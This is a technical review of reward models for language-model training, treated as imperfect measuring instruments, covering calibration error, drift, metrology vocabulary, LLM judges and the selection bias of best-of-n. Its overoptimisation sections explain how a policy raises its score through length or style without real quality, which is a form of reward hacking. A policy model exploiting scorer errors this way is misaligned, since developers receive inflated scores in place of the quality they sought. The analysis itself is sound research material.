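# Reward models as imperfect measuring instruments: calibration error, drift, and the limits of overoptimization

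## Reward models, the policies trained on them, and the vocabulary of measurement

A reward model is a neural network that gives numerical scores to a language model's answers. Developers train it on human judgments and then use it in place of human judges, because a language model in training produces far more answers than people could read. The language model being scored is called the policy. Developers either train the policy to score high or select its highest-scoring answers. True quality is what the score should track, though people disagree about what it consists of, and even about whether it is one stable thing.

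The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, a position paper from Bloomberg, Gehrmann (2025) traces it from games and robotics in 2017 to text summaries in 2020 and then to OpenAI's InstructGPT. A learned reward model matters less where a program can check the answer, as with many math problems, but it remains useful where a reader has to judge quality.

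### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes three stages of training. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good human-written answers. They then show raters two or more answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, because comparing answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. They train a reward model on these choices and, in the last stage, optimize the policy against it.

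For example, PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments, includes a comparison of two answers to the question of who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4, whose answer was preferred, named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

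P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores imply that people are equally likely to prefer either answer. A gap of 1 implies that they prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the raters' choices most probable, which is done by maximizing the average of log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. The network is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, is replaced by a layer that outputs a single number.

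Liu and colleagues show that if that last layer is linear, the fit amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the chosen and rejected answers in thousands of internal features. Any feature that tends to distinguish chosen from rejected answers in the data can receive weight. GPT-4's answer about South Africa was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious than the other answer, and the rater's single click does not show which of these qualities influenced the choice.

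The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt would leave the probabilities unchanged. A score of 4 therefore means nothing on its own. Whether scores stay stable from one measurement to the next is a separate question.

### Optimizing the policy

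The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change. Optimization pressure depends only on n and increases as n grows.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left unchecked, this can carry the policy far from its starting point and into regions where the reward model is wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximize

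average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The reference is normally the fine-tuned model from the first stage, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference's, averaged over the policy's own answers. If a policy drops answers that made up half of the reference's probability and doubles the probability of each remaining answer, its KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Researchers use KL divergence as a rough gauge of how far optimization has gone.

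The objective's exact solution is a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference's probability times e^(score/τ). If τ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one answer by 0.3, that answer's probability relative to a correctly scored answer is e^3, or about 20, times what it should be. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it applies equally whether a point of score comes from real quality or from error.

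Training only approximates this solution. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm, samples answers and makes those that score higher than expected more likely and the others less likely. It limits each step by clipping the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. PPO needs a second network to estimate the expected score, but group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does not. GRPO draws a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each score, which cancels the unknown constant for that prompt. It then usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers in a group are equally good, the small differences between their scores are pure error, and this division enlarges them to the size of a real signal.

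### Overoptimization and Goodhart's law

Suppose that longer answers in the training data were mostly better, and that the fitted reward model scores each answer at its true quality plus half a point per hundred words. A policy starts with 40-word answers that have a true quality of 1.0 and a score of 1.2. Training lengthens them to 150 words by adding explanations that were missing, which raises quality to 2.0 and the score to 2.75. Further training lengthens them to 450 words by restating the question and repeating the conclusion. Quality falls to 1.8, but the score rises to 4.05. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores predict that 79% of raters would prefer the 450-word answer to the 150-word one, compared with 45% if the formula is applied to true quality.

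Overoptimization occurs in the last stretch, from 150 words to 450, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The scores alone don't show where this begins, because they rise in the same way during the first stretch, when training did what its developers wanted. Researchers have since fitted scaling laws to this rise and fall in true quality.

The numbers are invented, but Gehrmann collects earlier findings that reward models and automatic judges do favor wordy answers, confident-sounding answers, and style over content. Older metrics, which counted the words an output shared with a human reference text, failed more crudely. When researchers trained translation and summarization systems against them in the 2010s, the systems learned to produce text that scored well but was not fluent. Later metrics that compared meaning reduced this problem considerably but did not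 end it, and Gehrmann thinks an unhackable reward model is probably impossible.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is usually worded as saying that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. For reward models, Gehrmann attributes the problem to rare answers. A score can match human preferences well on ordinary answers but diverge from them on rare ones, and optimization makes those rare answers common.

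### Terms from metrology

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a settled vocabulary for how instruments go wrong. A joint committee of eight international organizations, including the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), maintains it. The definitions below simplify the wording of the third edition, OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012). The right-hand column applies them to reward models.

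| Term | Meaning in metrology | Counterpart for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | The quantity that someone intends to measure | True quality of an answer |
| Systematic error | The part of the error that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements | Undue credit for length that comes back each time developers retrain the reward model |
| Random error | The part that varies unpredictably over repeated measurements | Score differences between copies trained with another random seed or another sample of comparisons |
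| Measurement uncertainty | The spread of values that one can attribute to the measurand, given what one knows | The range of true quality compatible with a score |
| Calibration | Relating readings to known reference values, then using that relation to turn readings into results | Comparing scores with human judgments and deriving a correction |
| Instrumental drift | A change in readings over time because the instrument has changed | A new version of the scorer giving other scores to the same answers |
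| Traceability | A documented, unbroken chain of calibrations back to a reference | A record from the score through the labels to the raters and their instructions |

Some of these terms transfer more easily than others. A measurand needs a specification. In OIML's example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, so a reading taken with the rod at 23 °C needs a correction. The specification for an answer would have to state who judges it, under what instructions, and with how much time to check the facts. Any detail left open adds to what metrologists call definitional uncertainty, the minimum uncertainty that even the best instrument can achieve.

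Scoring the same text repeatedly doesn't reveal a reward model's random error, because a frozen model returns essentially the same number each time and so might look like a perfect instrument. To see any variation, one has to retrain the model. The error that differs between the retrained copies is individual error, and the error they have in common is shared error. In the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2026) warn of the same problem with language models that serve as judges, whose habit of favoring whichever answer comes first can be perfectly repeatable and so escape an analysis of reliability.

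The length of an answer is close to what metrologists call an influence quantity, which does not affect the quantity being measured but changes how the reading relates to it. OIML's example is bilirubin in blood plasma, which disturbs a direct measurement of haemoglobin. The parallel is imperfect because extra words sometimes do make an answer better, so a correction that removed every effect of length would also remove some real differences in quality from the score.

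In machine learning, unlike in metrology, "calibration" mostly means probability calibration, which requires that people prefer an answer 73% of the time when the scores imply a 73% preference for it. Metrologists also distinguish calibration from adjustment, which changes the instrument so that it gives the right readings. Retraining a reward model is an adjustment in this sense, and OIML notes that an adjusted instrument usually needs to be calibrated again.

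The official definition of drift covers changes in the instrument and excludes changes in the thing measured. A frozen reward model cannot drift by that definition, even when its scores stop tracking true quality because the policy now writes a different kind of answer. For reward models, drift has to mean any change over time in the relation between score and quality, whether the reward model or the policy's answers changed.

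Current practice falls furthest short on traceability and uncertainty. Uncertainty grows with every link in a chain of calibrations, and many reward models have long chains because automatic metrics often produce part of their training data. Gehrmann observes that developers pay little attention to which metrics these are. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024) holds that a measurement is incomplete without a stated uncertainty, but an ordinary reward model outputs a single number with no uncertainty attached.

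### Where the thermometer comparison breaks down

Thermometers drift too, which matters a great deal in nuclear waste storage and the heat treatment of aircraft parts. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* describes a remedy from the machine learning group at NPL, Britain's National Physical Laboratory: an algorithm that recognizes the plateau in the readings when a material melts and attaches an uncertainty to its result. The plateau provides a check on the thermometer because the material's melting point doesn't change as the thermometer drifts.

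The main difference between a reward model and a thermometer is that training changes what the reward model measures, the policy's answers, so as to raise the reading.

Metrologists know that some measurements disturb the object being measured. A voltmeter can draw enough current to lower the voltage of the battery it measures, and OIML prescribes a correction calculated from the internal resistances of the two devices. That disturbance follows a known law, and nothing steers it toward high readings. A thermostat is more like a policy trained on a reward model, since it heats a room until the thermometer reaches a set value. But a thermostat can change the reading only by changing the room's temperature, while a policy has many ways to change the reward model's score without changing the quality the score is meant to measure.

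Automated laboratories face a milder version of this problem, because an algorithm chooses each new sample based on earlier readings. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends measuring stable reference materials between samples and fixing in advance how large a deviation triggers an alarm. After an alarm, the paper recommends pausing the optimization, setting aside all data since the last valid check, and recalibrating. It adds that adaptive selection changes what the laboratory samples, so a calibration has to hold across the relevant conditions and not merely on average. This second requirement is harder to meet for a reward model, because rescoring a fixed set of old answers can show that the scorer has changed but reveals little about how well it handles kinds of answers that did not exist when people labeled the set.

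### Learned models as instruments

Several researchers favor the comparison with instruments. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) uses the concept of the measurand to examine whether the variable a medical model predicts adequately represents the one its users care about. Truong and Koyejo treat all AI evaluation as inference about hidden properties. For systems that optimize against the test, they use causal inference and mechanism design, the economic theory of setting rules for self-interested players, because the usual theory of measurement error doesn't account for such strategic behavior.

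Gehrmann compares reward models to evaluation metrics, the automatic scores researchers use to judge finished systems, and argues that the two do the same job while separate research communities keep solving the same problems. In a sample of up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the fields. Two small experiments tested whether this separation does harm. The first tested a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark. It picked the better translation from English into Chinese 86% of the time, against 80% for the much larger GPT-4o, but did worse from German into English, at 59% against 71%. In the second, general language models judged whether a summary was faithful to its article. A metric trained for this task reached a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, against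 0.50 for the best general model. Two of the general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time, which hints that the models share errors.

These results show that reward-model researchers overlooked some instruments that work well on narrow tasks, but they do not show that training with better-measured rewards produces a better policy. Gehrmann also does not want the fields to merge. A metric can cover one well-defined aspect, while a reward model must score nearly everything and also reflects its developer's rules, such as which requests to refuse. Two companies' reward models may therefore have different measurands.

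Work on language models as judges, which score answers according to a written instruction, uses the language of measurement most freely. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) describes an unvalidated judge as an instrument of unknown calibration and calls for a protocol that can withhold a ranking. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) splits a judge's reliability into four parts, including the accuracy of its verdicts and its resistance to known biases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) make the most direct case for borrowing ideas from measurement. They point out that when a new version replaces an old judge, all scores may shift together, answers may change places in the ranking, or the judge may stop telling answers apart. These distinctions change what an engineer should do, because a correction curve can repair only the first fault and an average score does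 not show which one has occurred.

Metrologists have also begun to take an interest in AI. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the joint committee behind the vocabulary, a workshop in November 2025 concluded that the metrology and AI communities need a shared terminology for AI. The committee's own working groups could not agree on a new definition of measurement uncertainty, and the draft fourth edition of the vocabulary kept the old one.

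There are good reasons to doubt that concepts borrowed from measurement will help improve reward models. A thermometer relies on a physical theory and a fixed point that anyone can reproduce, whereas a reward model relies on raters who disagree with one another, and no theory predicts its errors on answers outside its training data. The borrowed concepts are useful only if they lead developers to a fix they would otherwise have missed, and if that fix still works once a policy is optimized against the corrected score.

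## What a reward score means and how its calibration is measured

Reward scores can be compared between answers to the same prompt, but not reliably across prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each point by which one answer outscores another multiplies the odds that it is preferred by e, or about 2.7. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves these odds unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. An answer about tax that scores 3 may therefore be worse than an answer about cooking that scores 1.

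### Aligning the zeros

These constants cause trouble when developers combine several reward models. For example, model A might give two answers scores of 1.0 and 2.0, while model B gives them 6.5 and 6.0. A cautious developer might keep the lower score for each answer. That yields 1.0 and 2.0, which are A's scores, so B's opposite ranking has no effect. Subtracting 10 from both of B's scores leaves B's preferences unchanged, but the lower scores become −3.5 and −4.0, and the first answer now wins. A median over three models has the same fault because it tends to return the scores of the model with the middle constant. An average does not, because the averaged constants shift the scores of all answers to a prompt equally.

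*Helping or Herding?* (2023) calls such minimums and medians meaningless and proposes a small training penalty on the square of r(chosen) + r(rejected), which centers the two scores of each pair around zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, applies the same penalty and describes it as crucial but often overlooked. Without it, the spread of scores across several models partly reflects their different constants, which a developer could mistake for uncertainty about the answer. The resulting zero is only a convention that marks the middle of a typical training pair for that kind of prompt, so an answer that scores 0 is bad if both answers in such pairs were bad.

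Another way to get a common zero is to train on absolute judgments. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took 186,000 answers from real chatbot conversations and had a language model grade each one on a four-level scale, mostly from what the user wrote next. To test whether scores were comparable across prompts, they used 948 held-out answers and measured how often an answer that satisfied its user outscored an unsatisfying answer to a different prompt. WildReward clearly beat several reward models trained on comparisons. The test favored WildReward because the test labels came from the same procedure as its training data. Even so, there was no reason to expect the other models to do well, since their training data never compare answers to different prompts.

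How much the scale of a reward score matters depends on how developers use the score. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That is true of best-of-n, where any transformation that preserves the order leaves the winner unchanged. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so the unit matters there.

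### Testing the unit

Suppose developers collect many pairs of answers whose scores differ by 1, which implies that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. If people prefer it only 60% of the time, the reward model is overconfident. A 60% preference corresponds to a gap of log(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41.

If the same factor inflates every gap, multiplying all scores by 0.41 corrects the calibration. Best-of-n would still pick the same answers. In reinforcement learning, using the inflated scores has the same effect as using correct scores with τ, the strength of the KL penalty, cut to 41% of its intended value. Training on corrected scores may or may not produce a better policy.

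The 60% is an average. It can arise because people disagree and raters split 60 to 40 on every pair, or because raters agree unanimously on every pair but the reward model ranks 40% of the pairs the wrong way round, an error rate that a better model could reduce. The two cases cannot be distinguished in most datasets, which record only one choice per pair.

To calibrate a reward model the way metrologists calibrate an instrument, researchers would need reference answers of agreed quality and a common zero. Probability calibration requires neither because it concerns only the differences between scores, so researchers can measure it on ordinary comparison data. For the same reason, a reward model can be well calibrated in this sense even if its individual scores have no meaning on their own.

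The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort comparisons into bins by the implied probability and compute

ECE = sum over bins of (share of comparisons in the bin) × |average implied probability − observed preference rate|.

Suppose 1,000 comparisons are divided into three bins. The first bin has 400 comparisons, with an average implied probability of 55% and an observed rate of 54%. The second also has 400, with an average implied probability of 73% and an observed rate of 60%. The third has 200, with an average implied probability of 90% and an observed rate of 82%. Weighting each bin's gap by its share of the comparisons gives an ECE of 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 13 + 0.2 × 8, or 7.2 percentage points.

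The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (implied probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the rater chose the answer and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. When people prefer an answer 60% of the time, predicting 60% gives an average score of 0.240, and predicting 73% gives 0.257. Always predicting 50% gives 0.250, so in this case the overconfident model does worse than one that always predicts 50%. Because predicting the true rate gives the best expected score, the Brier score can also serve as a training signal. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses it to train language-model judges to state probabilities, alongside a logarithmic score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

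*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) explains a weakness in each measure. The Brier score usually stays above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because outcomes vary. ECE is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, but it can also be zero for a useless one. For example, a reward model that gives every answer the same score implies a 50% chance that either answer in a pair is preferred. Since each comparison is also counted with the answers swapped, the observed rate is exactly 50% too, and the ECE is zero. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy or the Brier score alongside ECE.

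### Measured calibration errors

WildReward's ECE was 2.76% on the RM-Bench benchmark, against 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. Peng and colleagues first applied Platt scaling, which converts a score gap into a probability with the formula sigmoid(a × gap + b). They fitted a and b on half of the benchmark and measured the error on the other half, so the 2.76% describes calibration after correction, on data similar to that used to fit the correction. Predictions were more reliable when the gap was wider. Accuracy was 87% on the half of the pairs with the widest gaps, compared with 77–78% on the whole set.

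*RewardUQ* reports an ECE below 10% for several kinds of reward model on RewardBench, another benchmark. Its tuning procedure discarded settings with an ECE above 5% on validation data, so the low values partly result from that selection. Most predictions from the smallest models, which have 0.6 billion parameters, were near 50%, which lowers the ECE for the reason just given. The rest were slightly overconfident.

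Benchmarks of this sort mark one answer as correct. Their calibration figures compare a model's confidence with its accuracy and do not measure whether 73% of people prefer an answer when the model predicts 73%.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined RewardBench 2, in which a reward model has to find the best of four answers. They converted each answer's score into a probability of being best by dividing its e^score by the sum of e^score over all four answers. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two answers. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for noticing off-topic answers, and weakest for math and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that confidence is a poorer guide in math because one small slip can ruin the whole answer.

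They also prove that good calibration on pairs does not guarantee good calibration on larger sets. In one example, people are equally likely to rank three answers in any of the six possible orders. A model assigns a probability of 1/3 to the order 1-2-3, 1/3 to its reverse and 1/12 to each of the other four. It correctly gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of ranking higher, but it gives answer 2 only a 1/6 chance of being the best of the three, when the true chance is 1/3. A model with a single score per answer cannot produce this exact pattern, but the researchers show that calibration on smaller sets fails to carry over for such models too. Calibration on pairs is therefore not quite the right test for best-of-n.

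Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use "calibrated" in another sense. An answer's calibrated reward is the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that it outscores, with ties counting half. This is a rank, and it does not depend on how many people prefer the answer. They used a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful answers to score 100 answers to each of 10 prompts, then plotted scores against ranks. On most prompts the plot was far from a straight line, by an amount that varied between prompts. A one-point difference in score can therefore cover a few ranks on one prompt and many on another.

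The researchers call this miscalibration, but a reward model with perfect preference probabilities could produce the same plots. If 95 of 100 answers are about equally good and five are terrible, correct scores should bunch at the top. Ranks are not affected by a prompt's constant or any other order-preserving distortion, but they discard the size of every gap, so 100 equally good answers still spread out evenly from 0 to 1. Ranks also have sampling error. By the bound the researchers use, 100 samples fix all ranks on a prompt to within about 14 percentage points, with 95% probability.

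Process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, allow a stricter test. Developers often read such a score as the probability that the language model will reach the right answer if it continues from that step. Park and colleagues checked this directly by having the language model continue many times from the same point and counting the correct answers. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open process reward model, on MATH500, which resembles its training data, and on the harder AIME competition problems. They then retrained its output layer on success rates from 500 other math questions. The table shows the ECE before and after this retraining for three of the six language models they used.

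| Language model solving the problems | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9% | 9.4% | 23.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.8% | 8.6% | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 11.0% | 8.6% | 50.8% | 6.9% |

Nearly all of the error was overestimation. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the Brier score before correction was 0.414, and overestimates accounted for 0.402 of it. One cause is that the process reward model receives the partial solution but no information about which language model will finish it. The same partial solution may have a good chance of success with a strong model and almost none with a weak one, so no single score can be right for both.

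The most impressive figure in the table is the least informative, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only about 0.4% of AIME problems on a first attempt, and a scorer that always predicted failure would have a tiny ECE. The corrected error was still 13.1% under a variant of ECE that weights all bins equally, however few predictions they contain.

### Equal calibration, different quantities

Two reward models can predict preferences equally well and be perfectly calibrated, yet measure different things. Suppose the answers in every pair differ in accuracy and length. In half of the pairs, the more accurate answer is also longer, and people prefer it 90% of the time. In the other half, the more accurate answer is shorter, and people split evenly. Overall, people prefer the more accurate answer 70% of the time, and the same is true of the longer answer. One reward model, based only on accuracy, always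 gives the more accurate answer a 70% chance of being preferred. Another, based only on length, always gives the longer answer a 70% chance. Both have an ECE of zero and pick the preferred answer 70% of the time, but they favor opposite answers in half of the pairs. Optimizing a policy against one would therefore produce very different answers from optimizing it against the other.

In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) calls the missing property "measurement stability". A learned measurement is stable if all versions that the same training procedure could legitimately have produced give equivalent readings for the same object, in every context where the quantity keeps its meaning. Readings are equivalent if they differ only by harmless changes of scale. For reward models, those changes include adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt, so a stability test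 should compare score gaps between answers to the same prompt rather than raw scores.

In an example with real temperature measurements, Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer air temperature from partly overlapping sets of chemical sensors, using data from an early period, and tested them on a later one. The models had similar errors, calibration and sensitivity to added noise, so they would have looked interchangeable in a standard evaluation. But the difference between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature, which random noise would not cause.

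The evidence is modest, coming from one pair of simple models whose readings differed by a few tenths of a degree. Even without it, testing a single trained model could not establish stability, because stability is a relation between models. A developer has to train several and compare them. Žliobaitė adds that an unstable model may still predict or rank well. In that case its output is a useful proxy but should not be called a measurement of the quantity.

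### Reliability statistics that describe the test

Psychologists have long used statistics that estimate a test's reliability from a single round of results, without knowing the right answers. Researchers have started to apply these statistics to language-model judges because human labels are expensive. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that some of these statistics do not measure the judge's reliability. Reliability is also a limited goal because, as Truong and Koyejo warn, a judge's bias can be perfectly repeatable.

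Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might contain. Because Zhu had built the answers, the correct verdict on every claim was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers and produced usable output for 180 of them. Zhu computed KR-20, a statistic that rises when the items of a test tend to rank the test takers in the same way. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that made no errors would therefore score about the same, so the 0.52 can't be read as the judge's reliability.

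This is because the design uses one judge and one instruction. Nothing about the judge varies, so its errors can't be separated from the differences between answers and between checklist items. The result then depends largely on which answers are scored. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality. The near-match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 was partly luck, because this judge's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient.

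Two other statistics can be mistaken for the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. A flawless judge scored between 0.54 and 0.68 on the dependability index, depending on the pass mark. It scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy, because that statistic treats the ten checklist items as a sample from a larger pool and counts chance variation in which items were picked as error. The real judge's decisions were correct 90% to 96% of the time.

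Zhu recommends also computing any such statistic on correct verdicts, to see what a perfect judge would get. Learning about the judge itself requires correct labels or several phrasings of the instruction. The labels were far more informative here. They showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of missing claims but rejected only 0.1% of those present, and that 25 of its 85 errors came from just 5 of the 130 checklist items, which an engineer could rewrite.

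### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Labels do not help validate a judge if developers compute the wrong statistic from them. Developers often correlate the judge's scores with reference scores across a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested whether a judge with a decent correlation can also pick the best answer to a given prompt. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, with four answers each and GPT-5 as the judge.

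The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average. Selecting the answer the judge scored highest captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick, and that answer was the best one 31.6% of the time. The overall correlation was higher because 74% of the variation in the judge's scores, and 81% in the reference scores, lay between prompts. The judge's scores reflected which prompts tended to get poor answers, which doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt.

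Ties made things worse. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When Landesberg showed the judge two answers side by side instead, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain captured rose from 21% to 61%. That test involved choosing between only two answers, and some pairs were very easy. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

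An easy benchmark can also hide the weakness. With the same judge, adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain from 21% to 67%. Some judges are better. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 reached a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the gain, while Llama-3.3-70B captured 19%. For all five judges in that sample, the overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation.

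Landesberg also tried to correct the scores by fitting an increasing curve from judge scores to reference scores. On average, this improved the overall correlation by about 23% but lowered the captured gain by 0.3 percentage points. An increasing curve cannot reverse the order of two answers, so it could not have raised the captured gain much.

These were language models that gave scores in round numbers. A reward model trained on comparisons gives continuous scores, so ties are rare. It can also add an arbitrary constant to all the scores for a prompt, so the overall correlation can also understate how well it ranks answers. It could rank every set of answers perfectly and still have scores that correlate poorly with quality across prompts. For best-of-n, developers should look at the correlation within prompts and the gain from actual selections.

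They should also measure both on answers from a single policy, as best-of-n does in practice. Landesberg's main test mixed answers from different models and instructions, which makes the differences easier to see. In a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers from one model, with GPT-5.2 supplying the reference scores, the overall correlation was 0.70. The judge picked the best answer 27.4% of the time, compared with about 25% by guessing, and captured 2.2% of the possible gain. The exact figures mean little with so few prompts, but answers from one policy tend to be similar, and a judge's errors matter most when differences are small.

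## How selecting for high scores enlarges measurement error

Metrologists have a standard rule for combining the errors in several readings into the error of a result. It also applies to reward models, for example when developers subtract one score from another or average several models' scores. But the rule doesn't account for how readings are selected, and best-of-n and reinforcement learning favor answers because their scores are high.

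### The law of propagation of uncertainty

The rule comes from JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), known as the GUM. Suppose someone calculates a result y from several inputs. Each input xᵢ has a standard uncertainty u(xᵢ), which is the standard deviation of the values one could reasonably attribute to it. The sensitivity cᵢ is the amount by which y changes when xᵢ changes by one unit. Then

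u(y)² = sum over i of cᵢ² u(xᵢ)² + 2 × sum over pairs i < j of cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The last term contains the covariances u(xᵢ, xⱼ), which are positive if the errors of two inputs tend to go in the same direction. If the errors are uncorrelated, the term is zero.

Covariance can raise or lower the uncertainty. Suppose a technician calibrates ten resistors against the same standard, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. All ten share the standard's error, so their total resistance is uncertain by 1 ohm, rather than the 0.32 ohm that independent errors would give. Similarly, when developers average reward models that share an error, the result is more uncertain than it would be if the errors were independent. For the gap between two scores, the sensitivities are +1 and −1, so a positive covariance reduces the uncertainty. If each score is uncertain by 1 and their covariance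 is 0.8, the gap is uncertain by only 0.63. An arbitrary constant added to every score for a prompt cancels completely when one of those scores is subtracted from another.

The law approximates y as a linear function of its inputs. When this is too crude, the Guide offers Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many possible values of the inputs and calculates y for each. JCGM also warns against leaving out dependencies between inputs.

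In best-of-16, the result is the winner's score, with a sensitivity of 1. That score is probably too high, because a favorable error helps an answer win. The law has no term for this bias, so a developer who applied it would give the winning score the same uncertainty as any other score and assume that it is as likely to be too low as too high. A Monte Carlo simulation would reveal the bias, but only if the developer simulated all 16 answers and the choice among them. In simple cases, algebra gives the same result.

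### The winner's expected error

Suppose that score = true quality + error, that both parts are normally distributed and independent, and that the error averages zero. If μ is the average quality of all answers, the average quality of answers with score s is

E[quality | score = s] = μ + (s − μ) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

This follows because, when two quantities are jointly normal, the average of the first given the second is a linear function of the second, with slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the second. Quality is independent of the error, so its covariance with the score is Var(quality). The variance of the score is Var(quality) + Var(error), so the slope is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). This is between 0 and 1, so an answer that scores above average is usually better than average, but by less than its score suggests.

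The formula also holds for the winner of a best-of-n selection. The selection depends only on the scores, so once a developer knows the winner's score, knowing that it won adds no information about its quality.

In best-of-16 sampling with quality and error variances of 1 and an average quality of 0, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50. The slope of expected quality against score is 1/2, so about 1.25 of the winning score is quality and the other 1.25 is error. Selecting with an error-free scorer would give an expected quality of 1.77.

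The KL distance for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.84 for n = 16. The table extends the example to other values of n. The chance that the scorer overrates the winner is exactly n/(n + 1).

| n | KL distance | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Chance that the winner is overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 94% |
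| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 99.9% |

Both the error and the quality grow with n, but more and more slowly. The highest of n standard normal draws averages slightly less than √(2 log n), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to calculate the most any selection rule could gain. For large n, the KL distance is close to log n − 1, so the winning score rises roughly with the square root of the KL distance.

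A worse reward model produces higher winning scores. If the error variance is 3 instead of 1, the winner of best-of-16 has an expected score of 3.53 but an expected quality of only 0.88. A developer who compared the two reward models by their winning scores would choose the worse one. The slope also falls if the error variance stays the same but the answers vary less in quality, as they tend to when they come from one policy.

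### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know this effect from choosing among projects. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average.

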